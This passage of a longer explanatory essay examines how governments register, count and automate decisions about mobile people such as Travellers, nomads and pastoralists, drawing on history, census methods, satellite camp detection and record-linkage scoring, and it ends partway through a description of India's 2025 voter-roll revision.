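Travellers still describe obstacles of this kind. Friends, Families and Travellers quotes Scottish government research in which Gypsies and Travellers felt that staff at the Department for Work and Pensions held derogatory views of them. The charity also describes the case of Michael, an Irish Traveller with very low literacy who lived in a council house. The department had reduced his payments because its records showed two other adults living with him, although he had lived alone for nine months. He fell more than £1,900 behind on his rent. He said that when he went to the job centre, a work coach saw his identity document, heard his accent and would not look him in the eye. The coach then made further mistakes while correcting the claim.

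These accounts come from claimants and don't include the staff's side. But Michael had an address, and he needed both a correct record and a fair-minded official. A program that simply updated his household details would have served him better than the work coach did.

Bovens and Zouridis take this argument seriously. They write that an expert system "will not look out the window" to see whether someone came by car. They cite Dutch research that found decisions were legally sounder when software fully supported officials. Most errors came when the software supported officials only partly and they trusted it too much.

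The critics' best answer is that applying a bad rule uniformly does not make it fair. Suppose an office's written rule asks for a utility bill, but five of its 20 clerks will quietly accept a charity's letter instead. Someone with only the letter has a 25% chance of being accepted by the first clerk they see, and a 60% chance if they try three. Software that enforces the written rule cuts that chance to zero. If the office changes the rule to accept the letter, the same software raises the chance to 100%, and the claimant no longer has to be persistent or likeable. Automation makes the written rule matter much more, which harms people without an address wherever the rule assumes they have one.

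Defenders also say that anyone can inspect a program, unlike a clerk's prejudices. In practice this can be difficult. Zouridis and colleagues found the decision rules in two large Dutch systems "virtually untraceable", because programmers had added to old code for years and even the experts could not separate the rules from the rest. Still, because Indiana used standard notices, one court was able to strike them all down at once. Challenging thousands of separate conversations with clerks would have been much harder.

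Most of this debate concerns software with fixed rules. A language model can read a paragraph explaining that a family moves between three lay-bys but, like a site manager's letter, the paragraph helps only if the agency changes its rules on what counts as proof. Letting the model make exceptions would revive the old worry that two people with the same story might get different answers.

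## The view that being recorded exposes people to control

Some people think that being recorded can do mobile people more harm than good. They point to governments that listed them in order to settle, watch or imprison them, and they argue that staying out of the records has sometimes kept people safe. A family that tells a benefits office which three lay-bys it uses, for example, also tells the government where to find it. Campaigners for better data and most critics of automation would accept that, because they want the family to get its money.

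### Why officials like people to stay put

Much of this view comes from James C. Scott, who set out in *Seeing Like a State* to explain why states so often seem to be enemies of "people who move around", including herders, Gypsies, vagrants and homeless people. Governments have repeatedly tried to settle them, usually without lasting success. Scott concluded that these attempts, like surnames, land surveys and population registers, were part of a wider effort to make society legible. A government that knows who people are and where they live can more easily tax them, conscript them and prevent revolts.

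Officials simplify because they don't know the places they govern. *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Scott, Cato Unbound, 2010) describes a road between Durham and Guilford, Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, which tells locals where it goes. But four other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher needs the official name, Route 77. A fixed address similarly identifies a person to officials who don't know them. A clerk a hundred miles away won't know who "the family in the blue van" are, even if a villager does.

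Official categories can also change what they describe. France once taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, so peasants built houses with fewer of them, which Scott says damaged their health for more than a century. Address requirements could similarly change how people live. When taxes, schools and votes all depend on a fixed address, a government may find it cheaper to settle the few people without one than to redesign every system.

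Scott does not think records lead to oppression on their own. The disasters in his book, such as forced resettlement in Tanzania, also depended on planners with too much faith in their plans, an authoritarian government and a society too weak to resist. He accepts that the same kinds of record support citizenship and welfare. People who want mobile groups to stay out of the records go further than he does.

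1. A government needs to identify and locate people before it can easily tax, police, move or help them. (Empirical)
2. Officials can use a record for purposes that the person in it never agreed to. (Empirical)
3. Governments have repeatedly used records to restrict mobile people. (Empirical)
4. People who stay out of the records escape some of this control. (Empirical)
5. For some mobile people, that protection is worth more than the rights and services they give up. (Partly a value judgement)
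6. Governments should therefore record these people as little as possible.

Historians have much better evidence that governments misuse records than that people escape control by avoiding them.

### Avoiding the state on purpose

In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), a history of highland Southeast Asia, Scott argued that many hill peoples descended from people who had fled valley kingdoms that demanded taxes, labour and soldiers. To avoid these demands, they moved their fields often and grew root crops, which tax collectors could not easily find or seize. Scott suggested more tentatively that some groups had even given up writing. LSE Review of Books (2017) credits the book with demolishing the idea that people lived outside states only because civilisation had not reached them.

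The historian Victor Lieberman replied in 2010 that Scott had little direct evidence that large numbers of people fled to the hills to escape valley kingdoms. Hill peoples in Borneo lived in much the same way without powerful kingdoms nearby to flee, so farmers in the hills may have practised shifting cultivation because it suits steep, forested land. The dispute is hard to settle because people who avoided being recorded left little written evidence.

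It is just as hard today to tell whether an uncounted family is hiding or no enumerator came. Many Romani, Roma and Traveller people hide their ethnicity, but most of them appear in plenty of official records, so they are avoiding being classified by ethnicity more than they are avoiding the state.

Scott himself thought his account stopped applying around 1950, when roads, aircraft and telephones had made the hills much easier to reach.

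### India's criminal tribes

Colonial Indian law treated people without a fixed address as suspect. Under *The Criminal Tribes' Act, 1871*, a provincial government that believed a whole "tribe, gang or class" was addicted to serious crime could seek permission to declare it criminal, and no court could question the declaration. If the group had no fixed home, the government had to report whether the group's trade was genuine or a cover for crime, and where officials would settle the group.

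A magistrate could then list the members, including those who had never committed a crime, and the district police chief kept the list. Rules under the Act could confine registered people to an area, require a pass to leave it and make them answer a roll call. Police could arrest those found outside it without a pass. Breaking the rules could mean six months in prison or a whipping. People could complain about an entry, but only to the same magistrate, though a more senior official could review the decision.

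A judgment by the Supreme Court of India (2024) describes how the system grew. A 1911 law added fingerprints and let officials take children aged six and over from their parents. In the princely state of Bhopal, police called the roll four times between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. Gwalior banned members of these tribes from keeping ponies or bicycles. Officials across India eventually listed about 150 communities.

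This history fits Scott's account well, though not perfectly. The Act let officials uproot groups that had already settled, which the judges call "forced nomadism". Officials also did not treat all movement as criminal. A note in *Settling the Citizen, Settling the Nomad* (2019), a history of these communities in western India, cites the anthropologist Anastasia Piliavsky on the Kanjars. Police restricted those they regarded as thieves, but Kanjar bards travelled widely and never came under the Act.

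After independence, a government committee found that, apart from a few hardened criminals, people in the listed tribes were as good as anyone else of similar means. India repealed the Act in 1952. The committee also recommended a new law for individual habitual offenders, and states passed their own versions. Most applied only to people who had been sentenced to prison at least three times, which was an improvement because a person's own conduct now mattered. But the laws also provided for registers and fingerprinting, and several allowed limits on movement. Rajasthan's 1950 law treated a member of a listed tribe as a habitual criminal until a magistrate said otherwise, even without a conviction. Under Bombay's rules, a restricted person could get a one-day pass to leave the area between sunrise and sunset.

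Some prison rules kept the old categories much longer. According to Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Caste Discrimination in Indian Prisons Case*, manuals in three states described members of wandering or "criminal" tribes as dangerous and likely to escape. The Supreme Court struck such rules down in 2024. It also called the habitual-offender classification "constitutionally suspect". It left the state laws in force because nobody had challenged them in that case, but urged states to reconsider them. The Hindu's *How do habitual offender laws discriminate?* reported a few months later that 14 states and union territories still operated such laws. In early 2026, Supreme Court Observer listed the follow-up case as pending, with a hearing due in May.

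An Indian research and litigation group, the Criminal Justice and Police Accountability Project, has since asked the court to strike down Madhya Pradesh's 1937 police regulations. The Leaflet's *Madhya Pradesh's new police law comes under Supreme Court scrutiny* reports the group's claim that the regulations still require registers of criminal tribes and routine monitoring of "wandering gangs". At one police station in the state, 441 of the 509 women arrested under alcohol laws came from a single denotified community, and police had arrested some of them more than 20 times. These figures do not show how much the registers contributed to the arrests. Officers might recognise the women without using a register, or the community might sell more illegal alcohol than others do. But the 1871 Act's categories remained in police paperwork after the Act was repealed.

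### France's travel booklets

A French law of July 1912 on itinerant trades treated nearly everyone without a fixed home as a "nomad", except French fairground traders, who carried a simpler identity card. Nomads had to carry an anthropometric booklet with their fingerprints, photographs and body measurements, including the length of the right ear and the left foot. Police or the mayor stamped the booklet when its holder arrived to stay in a commune (the smallest unit of French local government) and again when the holder left. The law did not mention ethnicity, but politicians had argued for it mainly as a way to control Gypsies.

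The records became much more dangerous during the Second World War. In April 1940 the government banned nomads from travelling and used the 1912 definition to decide who counted as one. French authorities later interned about 6,000 to 6,500 people as nomads, starting under the German occupation and the Vichy government, and the last internees did not leave until 1946. The booklets made it harder for a family to deny that the ban applied to them, although gendarmes could have found many of these families without booklets because caravans are easy to see.

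In 1969 a French law replaced the anthropometric booklets with travel permits. Travelling people without a regular income had to have theirs stamped by the police every three months and risked up to a year in prison if they travelled without the permit. The law also required all permit holders to choose a commune to which they would officially belong. This commune counted as their address for marrying, paying tax and voting, although they had to wait three years before they could vote. Prefects could refuse the choice if travelling people already made up 3% of the commune's population.

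In 2012 France's Constitutional Council struck down the three-year wait to vote and the permit that had to be stamped every three months. It accepted that the state could require some document from people without a fixed home, because officials needed to identify and contact them. Parliament disagreed and abolished the remaining permits in January 2017. People without a home can now use the address of a municipal welfare centre or an approved charity, so the state evidently had a less intrusive way to reach them.

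### A police file in southern Sweden

In September 2013 the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* revealed that police in Skåne, in southern Sweden, kept a file called "Kringresande", or "itinerants". It listed more than 4,000 people, most of them Roma, and showed how they were related. More than 1,000 were children, some only two years old. Police said the file had begun as part of an investigation into violence between families, which might explain why it included some adults but hardly explains why it included such young children.

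Despite the title, most of these people had ordinary homes. The police used "itinerant" to mean Roma, so having a fixed address did not protect anyone.

Sweden's Commission on Security and Integrity Protection, which supervises police use of personal data, found within two months that the file was unlawful, but did not find that police had chosen people only for their ethnicity. Eleven of the people in it then sued the state. The Stockholm District Court ruled in 2016 that ethnicity was the only reason the police had recorded them and awarded each claimant 30,000 kronor, about €3,000. An appeal court upheld the ruling in 2017. The claimants won because the file itself violated their rights, so the courts did not have to decide how often officers had used it or whether it had led to any arrests.

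Scott's conditions for disaster may help explain why this ended differently from what happened in India. Journalists could expose the file and the people in it could sue, but only because the file had leaked.

### Registration as a source of rights

Historians of civil registration object that police lists are a poor guide to registration in general. In *The Right of Registration* (2007), Simon Szreter argued that an entry in England's parish registers, which began in 1538, could help ordinary people prove who their parents were, inherit property or claim poor relief. Szreter thinks this security also helped the economy, because people could leave home to look for work without losing their claim to relief.

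Under parish relief, a poor person usually had a right to help from only one parish, and a 1662 law let other parishes send away newcomers who seemed likely to need it. A family that never stayed anywhere long might have trouble showing which parish it belonged to. Registration helped people who moved occasionally much more than it helped those who moved all the time.

Keith Breckenridge, who edited *Registration and Recognition* (2012) with Szreter, has studied South Africa. The state there fingerprinted Black workers to control their movement but neglected to register births among rural Africans. Police could use the fingerprints against people, who lacked the birth records they could have used themselves. The country later used fingerprints to help pay pensions, so the technology did not have to be used for control.

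Being unrecorded does not keep the police away either. The 1871 Act required landowners and village headmen to report the arrival of anyone they reasonably suspected of belonging to a criminal tribe, registered or not. England's Vagrancy Act of 1824 let police arrest people for sleeping rough without listing them first. Scott also points out that early governments knew so little about people that they often demanded too much from them, causing them to flee or revolt. The economist Brad DeLong, in a reply to Scott summarised by Cato Unbound, argues that a state cannot protect people from local disorder if it cannot see them.

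Records can also expose what officials do. The research group in Madhya Pradesh could show whom police were arresting only because it could tell which women belonged to the denotified community. In its 2024 judgment, the Supreme Court ordered prisons to delete the caste column from their registers. Deleting the column makes it harder for warders to assign cleaning work by caste, but also for inspectors to check whether any still do.

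These replies seriously weaken the case for recording mobile people as little as possible. The case against separate police registers for them is still strong, because such a register gives the people in it nothing they can use. A family can, however, keep a birth certificate and show it to a school or a court. Records like the French permits are harder to judge, because they gave people a place to vote but also made them report to the police.

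### What AI changes

Scott's officials needed simple categories because a clerk can handle only so much detail, but software can handle far more. In "Seeing like a market" (2017), the sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy described how companies collect whatever data people leave behind and sort it afterwards, so they have less need to fit everyone into the same categories first. A government that worked this way could in principle track a family as it moved and decide which office should pay it, so the family would no longer have to settle to be legible.

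The family would also find it much harder to disappear. A French permit stamped every three months showed the police where its holder was four times a year. A phone that connects to a network once an hour leaves about 8,760 records a year, without its owner having to carry a special booklet or report to anyone. Police usually need legal authority to get these records.

In a short 1990 essay, the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze described a city, imagined by his collaborator Félix Guattari, where people open barriers with an electronic card that might not work on a particular day. A computer tracks their position and controls where they can go. Deleuze was speculating and was not writing about nomads in particular, but the example shows how a government could stop forcing people to settle and still control them closely.

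Henry Farrell and Fourcade took up Scott's argument directly in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023). They think algorithms still put people into categories, but that these categories change often and are usually invisible to the people in them. This makes the categories harder to organise against. *Settling the Citizen, Settling the Nomad* describes how, around independence, India's former criminal tribes used their official label and history of movement to demand rights. People whom a risk model has grouped together would have no shared label to campaign under, and might never find out they were in a group.

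Other researchers doubt that automated systems now handle irregular lives so well. Ranjit Singh and Steven Jackson studied India's Aadhaar system and in 2021 described some of its users as "low-resolution citizens". The system represents these people badly, perhaps because a scanner cannot read their fingerprints or their details differ between databases, so they have to do extra work to get services. The government holds their data, but they still cannot always collect their rations.

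Another, simpler reason to doubt that AI would reduce the pressure to settle is that an English council evicting a roadside camp usually knows where the families are. It evicts them because it wants the land back or the neighbours have complained, and better software does not give the families anywhere else to stop. Meanwhile, phones and cameras already record people's movements, whether or not the government changes its attitude to nomads. Mobile people are therefore more likely to lose the ability to hide than to be left free to keep moving.

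## Can new counting methods reach people whom censuses miss?

A family's phone can produce thousands of location records a year while the national census misses the family altogether. A census office sends a form or an online code to each dwelling on its list, reminds households that don't reply, and then sends someone to knock. When nobody answered in the 2020 US census, staff accepted answers from a neighbour or building manager, or inferred the household's characteristics from those of others nearby, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2020 Decennial Census*. None of these steps covers a family in a tent or van that isn't on the list.

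Every census misses people, so many census offices run a check survey soon afterwards. Staff pick a sample of small areas, count the residents again without using the census results, then work out which people appear in both counts.

### Estimating the people nobody counted

The check survey misses people too, so staff can't just add the extra people it finds. They use this formula instead, where N is the estimated true population:

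N = (first count × second count) ÷ people matched in both

If a second count finds 90% of the people in the first count, researchers can estimate the total population by assuming that the second count found 90% of everybody. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish are in the next.

In an invented district of 10,000 people, 9,000 are settled and 1,000 are mobile. Two independent counts each find 95% of the settled people and 50% of the mobile people.

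| | Settled | Mobile | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True population | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| In the census | 8,550 | 500 | 9,050 |
| In the check survey | 8,550 | 500 | 9,050 |
| In both (on average) | 8,122.5 | 250 | 8,372.5 |
| Estimate from the formula | 9,000 | 1,000 | about 9,782 |

The formula gives exactly the right total for each group on its own. For everyone together, it gives about 9,782 people, so the office would report that the census missed 732 people when it missed 950. The error arises because the people in the census are mostly settled, and settled people are easier to find again. The check survey finds 92.5% of the people in the census but only 90.5% of the whole population, and the formula treats those two percentages as equal.

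An office can reduce this error by estimating each group separately. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), a review by an American scientific advisory body, explains that the US Census Bureau groups people by traits that affect their chance of being counted, such as race and whether they rent or own their home. But an office can separate mobile people from settled ones only if its forms record who is mobile.

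Separate groups also won't help if both counts miss the same people. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 mobile people never come near an enumerator, and each count finds 500 of the other 700. About 357 people will be in both counts, and the formula will give a mobile population of 700, which leaves out the same 300 people the census missed.

Mistakes in matching can instead push the estimate up. In the first example, 250 mobile people were in both counts. If staff fail to recognise 100 of them because they moved between the counts, the estimate for mobile people rises from 1,000 to 1,667. A check survey can therefore badly underestimate or overestimate the number of people who move often.

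### What the American survey leaves out

The US Census Bureau checks its census with a survey that it tries to keep independent. Survey staff don't use the census address list, but make a new list of housing in each sampled block. They can then find homes the census list missed, such as a flat behind a shop, but this helps much less with counting families who have no housing.

The Census Bureau (2022) used the 2020 survey to estimate a national net undercount of 0.24%, or 782,000 people, which was not statistically different from zero. In this net figure, people counted twice offset people missed. The bureau also estimated 18.8 million omissions, although the census total may have included some of these people through records that staff filled in statistically.

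The 2020 census had a net undercount of 5.64% for American Indians and Alaska Natives living on reservations, while it overcounted non-Hispanic White people by 1.64%. The Congressional Research Service's *The Post-Enumeration Survey of the Decennial Census* lists people on reservations among the groups that censuses persistently undercounted from 1990 to 2020. The National Academies say the undercount has grown since 2010, when it was 4.88%, but the Census Bureau says the two figures are not statistically different. The bureau's reading is safer because the 2020 post-enumeration survey was smaller and had more trouble getting replies.

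Most people on reservations live in houses, though many have no ordinary street address. The 5.64% undercount on reservations is therefore a poor estimate of how many mobile people the census misses. The rate is probably higher for people with no dwelling.

The Post-Enumeration Survey, which is used to check the census, does not measure what share of homeless people in shelters or on the street the census missed. According to the Census Bureau's *Similarities and Differences Between the 2020 Demographic Analysis and Post-Enumeration Survey*, the survey covers only the household population and leaves out remote Alaska and "group quarters". The bureau uses this category for people in student halls and nursing homes, and also for people it counts at shelters, soup kitchens and outdoor sites.

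The US Census Bureau has another method that doesn't depend on addresses. It adds up births, subtracts deaths and allows for migration, using health insurance records for the oldest people. The results suggested that the 2020 census missed about 5.4% of children under five. But the method produces only national estimates, broken down by age, sex and whether people are Black, so it can't show whether the missing children lived in vans or in overcrowded flats.

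### How herders drop out of African statistics

For decades, Mali's census form has had roughly what campaigners for India's 2027 census wanted, a place for people who move, but it has helped less than one might hope. The demographer Sara Randall (2012) found in *Where have all the nomads gone?* that enumerators had to mark each household as nomadic or settled, but that their manuals for 1976 and 1987 did not explain how to decide. The published report on the 1987 census defined nomads as people who moved constantly in search of water and did not farm. That definition was not in the enumerators' manual, and many herders also farm.

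Officials in Mali kept changing how they counted nomads. A former enumerator told Randall that in 1976 teams near Gao drove out to the camps and went from tent to tent. In 1987 officials told nomads to gather at set points, so the census could easily miss herders who couldn't leave their animals. In 2009 teams went out again, to the water holes where herders spend the hot season. A civil servant in Kidal recalled that many still refused to take part, because they bought their food and saw doctors in Algeria.

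The 2009 census recorded 133,084 nomads. A later article put the number at about 1.25 million, apparently by treating whole ethnic groups as nomadic. These figures measure different things, and neither is a reliable count of people who move.

In 1977, Niger asked the much better question of whether all, part or none of the household moved with its animals. The government never published the answers, blaming poor mapping. Ethiopia's 1984 census did not reach the nomadic lowlands or several other areas. Officials estimated that 19% of the population lived in the places it missed and assumed these people were much like everyone else.

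Until 2002 Tanzania grouped herders, fishermen and honey collectors as a "migratory population". It recorded their age, sex and marital status but never gave them the longer questionnaire about housing and living standards. Kenya has held a census every ten years since 1969, but its forms record ethnicity and not mobility, so the results don't distinguish a Maasai herder on the move from a Maasai civil servant in Nairobi.

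Counts of herders can also be too high. The recorded populations of some pastoral districts in Kenya grew implausibly fast between 1999 and 2009, and the government wanted to count them again. Drought and conflict had brought people in, but the census would also help decide electoral boundaries, which gave communities a reason to want large numbers. A falling count can be accurate. In Mauritania, where the dominant political group comes from a nomadic tradition, officials used tribal structures to find people. Their estimate of the nomadic share of the population fell from 77% in the mid-1960s to just over 30% in the late 1970s, mostly because people had settled.

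Household surveys make the gaps worse, because they usually draw their samples from census areas. Randall found that in Mali's three northern regions, national health surveys in 1987 and 1995 covered only towns, and those in 2001 and 2006 covered only settled people. Survey reports often say that nomads are too few to affect the national results. This is usually true, but a national vaccination rate can hide low vaccination in a small group, just as an overall refusal rate can hide how often claimants without an address are refused.

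### Drawing circles on a map

Researchers can sample land instead of using a list of dwellings. *Sampling Nomads*, by Himelein, Eckman and Murray, describes a 2012 test of this method in Afar, a largely pastoral region of Ethiopia. The researchers chose 125 random points and drew a circle around each, with a radius of 100 metres in towns and up to five kilometres in the emptiest areas. Interviewers had to search each circle and interview every household there that had livestock, whether or not it had a permanent home.

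A household enters the sample if one of the random points falls close enough to it. If all the circles are the same size, its chance of selection is:

p = 1 − (1 − πr²/A)^c

Here r is the radius, A is the area of the zone and c is the number of circles. In the zone along the main rivers and swamps, interviewers visited 49 circles with a one-kilometre radius in an area of 3,538 square kilometres. Each household there had about a 4.3% chance of selection, so each one they found stands for about 23. (The full calculation also allows for circles that overlap from neighbouring zones.)

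Interviewers reached 102 of the circles and gathered usable data on 784 households with 3,698 members. Only 127 of these people had no permanent dwelling. This gives an estimate of about 4,700 such people in the study area, or 2% of its livestock-owning population, with a 95% confidence interval of 94 to 9,307. The interviewers found people whom an ordinary survey would have missed, but too few to say much about them.

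The survey also depended heavily on its interviewers. Floods, Ramadan fasting and tension between local people and the government made the work difficult, and the survey coordinator was briefly kidnapped. Teams reached all 20 of the circles where the coordinator went with them, but only 82 of the other 105. They were more likely to skip large circles and those far from a main road, and some supervisors' teams did much worse than others. Supervisors had blamed flooding and rough terrain, but these explained little of the pattern. This suggests that some teams didn't try very hard, though it is understandable that they wouldn't want to walk far in extreme heat.

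The survey counted far fewer livestock than a conventional survey about six months earlier, which had found nearly six times as many cattle. Himelein and colleagues doubted the conventional survey too, because data-entry staff had sometimes filled blanks with answers from other households. Without a reliable total, nobody could tell how many animals or people the new method had missed. Ethiopia's statistics agency still decided to use the new method in pastoral areas for its next agricultural census.

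### Can satellites see tents that move?

Many of the circles in Afar contained no livestock. Satellite images can show surveyors where camps are before they set out. Wild, Glowacki and colleagues (2019) used such images in *Making Pastoralists Count* to survey the Nyangatom, about 25,000 herders near Ethiopia's border with South Sudan. Nyangatom camps are easy to recognise from above because each has a ring of livestock enclosures around a cluster of huts. Grazing animals keep the ground bare, so plants growing inside the ring suggest that people have left.

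The team marked 225 settlements containing 3,099 huts by eye on satellite images, and later chose 25 settlements to visit. Scouts had seen people at two of them in the week before the survey, but everyone had left by the time the interviewers came. People had left two others earlier, and the team never found a fifth, probably because of a wrong coordinate. Satellite images can therefore show homes that move, at least when people build them in such a distinctive pattern. But the interviewers found nobody to survey at one in five of the chosen settlements, even though the images were only a few months old.

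Interviewers spoke to just over 340 Nyangatom mothers. About 63% of their youngest children aged one or two had ever had a vaccine, compared with 84% across the wider region. But the team had sampled only three clusters of settlements, so the 95% confidence interval for the 63% figure runs from 23% to 90.5%. Many of the men were away with the cattle and took no part.

Wild and colleagues did not try to estimate the total population, and counting huts would give only a rough estimate. If 25,000 people share 3,099 huts, the average is about eight people per hut. An error of two people in that average would change the total by about 6,000.

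Marking the camps across more than 5,000 square kilometres took only about six hours. In *Leveraging deep learning models to increase the representation of nomadic pastoralists*, Liu, Maples and colleagues (2025) trained an image-recognition model to do this step automatically. In testing, with the model set to find 95% of real settlements, 97% of its detections were real. When they ran it over 5,400 square kilometres of the same part of Ethiopia, the share of its detections that were real fell to 71%, and with cheaper, blurrier images it was 61%.

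Liu and colleagues suggest that some settlements in the larger area looked different from those in the training images. The rarity of active settlements there probably matters at least as much. About one test image in 19 showed an active settlement, compared with perhaps one in 400 in the larger area. The model's false alarm rate fell from roughly one in 600 empty images during testing to one in 1,000 afterwards, but there was far more empty land where false alarms could occur.

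The model narrowed about 300,000 image tiles to 1,100 for a person to check, but the person in the earlier study needed only six hours without it. At that speed, one person could search the whole of Ethiopia in about eight months. AI would make it practical to repeat the search every month, which would be useful for people who move. But a health ministry would also have to buy new images every month and send someone to the camps.

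The main tests left out abandoned camps, which are harder for the model. When Liu and colleagues included them in a test in Kenya, precision fell from 98% to 80%, even for a model already trained on the Ethiopian images. They also labelled the camps from images without checking on the ground. *Leaving no one behind*, a review, reports that researchers in Cameroon did check and found that more than 75% of probable camps were real, but the images missed eight camps that local guides knew about. A better model might recognise those eight, but it could not find a camp set up after the satellite had passed.

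Researchers can keep track of a family between images by phone. In *The use of mobile phones for demographic surveillance of mobile pastoralists*, Jean-Richard, Crump and colleagues (2014) tested this by phoning camp leaders and their wives in 20 camps in Chad every two weeks for 12 or 18 months. The method doesn't require a fixed location, but someone has to find the camp and get a phone number first.

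### Population grids and missing people

Many governments and aid agencies use population grids, which divide a country into small squares and estimate how many people live in each. The usual method splits a district's census total among its squares. The simplest grids assign the same number of people to each square, while others use machine learning to assign more people to squares near buildings, roads or lights at night.

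A grid of this kind repeats any undercount in its census. Suppose a district has 12,000 people but its census missed 2,000 herders. However well the software recognises tents, it can distribute only the 10,000 people the census counted. If it places 500 of them in the herders' camps, it has to take 500 away from the villages.

In *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025) compared five gridded population datasets with dam authorities' reports of how many people they had resettled from 307 areas in 35 countries. They used each dataset's estimate for the same land at least five years before the dam was finished. All five datasets underestimated the population, by 53% to 84%.

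They suspect that censuses are largely to blame, since all five grids rely on them, but that can't be the whole explanation. If it were, censuses would be missing more than half of rural people, and even Paraguay's 2012 census, one of the worst examples they give, may have missed only about a quarter. Dams also flood valleys, where rural people often live close together. If a district has a perfect census but half its people live in a valley covering a tenth of the land, a grid that spreads everyone evenly will put only a tenth of the district's people there, which is 80% too low.

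*How accurate are WorldPop-Global-Unconstrained gridded population data at the cell-level?*, a simulation of one region of Namibia, also found little sign that old or inaccurate census data caused most of the errors in individual squares. It covered only one of the grids, but supports the idea that putting people in the wrong place is a large part of the problem.

The dam test has other limits. Two-thirds of the areas were in China, and the data stopped at 2010, by which time the best grid was only 32% too low. The test is also weak evidence about nomads, because officials who counted the households in a valley before a dam flooded it might well have left out herders who used it for two months a year.

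Researchers can avoid some of the error inherited from censuses by counting everyone in a sample of small areas, estimating how many people live in each kind of building, and using those figures to estimate the population of the rest of the country. Láng-Ritter and colleagues recommend more of these local surveys. The resulting estimates could include people whom the census missed, but only if the sample included their camps.

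### Counting from government records

Some countries have largely stopped asking people to fill in census forms. Denmark carried out a census entirely from official registers in 1981, and several others have followed. Statisticians combine tax, health, school and benefit records, and count people whose records show recent signs of living in the country. Someone who never received a census form can still be counted because she took her child to a doctor.

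Governments still disagree about how much of the traditional census to replace. In June 2025, New Zealand announced that it would replace its traditional census with government records and smaller surveys from 2030. The same month, Britain's statistics authority recommended keeping a questionnaire for the 2031 census of England and Wales.

Records are better at showing that a person exists than where he is. If a man who lives in a caravan uses a relative's house as his care-of address, a records-based census will probably count him there. The national total will be right, but the council where he parks will have one resident too few in its count, and so less reason to provide a pitch. Nordic registers partly deal with this by letting people be registered in a municipality without having a dwelling there.

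Government records also lack answers to questions that no office asks. After a poor response to its 2018 census, New Zealand used government records to add about 11% of the people in the final count. It still could not publish official figures for membership of iwi, or Māori tribes, because too many people had not answered and the records couldn't supply the missing answers. A register would have the same problem with a question like Niger's about moving with animals.

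Statisticians can also use records as the second count in the formula, which costs less than sending out interviewers. This works well if people missed by the census are no more likely than others to be missing from the records. That is almost certainly not true of families with no birth certificates, no doctor and no benefit claim.

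## What happens when software matches the records of people who move?

A census based on government records depends on record linkage, which means matching records that belong to the same person. This is easy when the records share an identity number. Older records often have none, so the software has to rely on names, birth years and addresses. Every move then makes a person harder to match, even if each record was correct when a clerk made it.

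A missed match slightly distorts an estimate in a census, but it can stop someone from voting in India, where the Election Commission has been matching today's voters to rolls that are more than 20 years old.

### How software scores a match

In 1969 Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, statisticians at Canada's national statistics office, set out the theory behind most probabilistic record linkage. Their method treats each field as evidence and uses two probabilities for it. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records describe the same person, and the second, u, is the chance that it agrees when they describe different people.

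If the field agrees, the software adds log2(m/u) to the pair's score. If the field disagrees, the software adds log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. Each extra point doubles the odds that the records describe the same person.

In an invented example, an office scores a new record against an old one to decide whether they belong to the same person. Addresses match in 90% of pairs from the same person and 0.1% of pairs from different people, so a matching address adds log2(0.9/0.001), or 9.81 points, and a different address subtracts 3.32. Names match in 95% of pairs from the same person and 1% of pairs from different people, so a matching name adds 6.57 points. For birth years, the rates are 90% and 2%, so a matching year adds 5.49. The office links pairs that score 15 or more, sends those between 10 and 15 to a member of staff, and rejects the rest.

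| Person | Name | Birth year | Address | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | +6.57 | +5.49 | +9.81 | 21.87 | Linked |
| Has moved | +6.57 | +5.49 | −3.32 | 8.74 | Rejected |
| Has moved, and the system allows for frequent moves (m = 0.2) | +6.57 | +5.49 | −0.32 | 11.74 | Human review |

There is some justification for rejecting a possible match when a person has moved and the addresses differ. A search through 10,000 old records would find about two strangers who share the person's name and birth year. Even if the right record is among the 10,000, a candidate at a different address has only about a 4% chance of being correct.

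That 4% depends on the assumption that people rarely move, which is true on average. Suppose 5% of the population moves so often that only 20% of their true pairs share an address, while about 94% of everyone else's do. The average is still 90%, so an office that measured only the average would see nothing wrong. But for people who move often, the chance that the candidate is the right one is about 25%, which is too low for an automatic link but high enough to justify checking it.

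The office could use the gentler penalty for everyone. Settled people would still score 19.70 and the software would still link them. But staff would also have to review about two strangers for each person whose address doesn't match, or two million extra pairs for a million such people. The office could instead use the gentler penalty only for people who move often, but it would need to know who they are.

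A stable address also makes up for other mistakes. If a clerk misspells the name of someone who hasn't moved, the name subtracts about 4.3 points instead of adding 6.57. The total falls to about 11, so a member of staff still reviews the pair of records. The same misspelling leaves someone who has moved with about −2. Storing each person's earlier addresses would avoid much of this, because the software could compare the old record with all of them, but it would also give the office a history of where people have lived.

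### Rebuilding India's electoral rolls

In June 2025 the Election Commission of India ordered a Special Intensive Revision of the voter rolls in Bihar, a state with 78.9 million registered voters. According to The India Forum's *Can the SIR be Rectified?* (2026), the Commission has since extended the revision in phases to every state and union territory except Himachal Pradesh, Jammu and Kashmir, and Ladakh, where it plans to revise the rolls after the census.

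The Commission had good reasons to check the rolls. It had last gone door to door in Bihar in 2003 and had made only annual updates since. In those 22 years many voters had died or moved to cities, and some had registered twice. The Commission also argued that the constitution obliges it to enrol only citizens.

The procedure has five main steps.

1. A booth-level officer, who is responsible for one polling area, takes a form to each registered voter's home.
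2. The voter returns the form by a deadline. The draft roll leaves out anyone who doesn't, and officers mark these people as absent, shifted (moved away), dead or duplicate.
3. Officers and software link the remaining voters to the last intensive revision, usually from 2002 or 2003. Voters too young to be on that roll can use a parent's entry.
4. Voters with no link, or with a link that looks inconsistent, can get a notice asking for an explanation or documents.
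5. People can file claims and objections before the Commission publishes the final roll.

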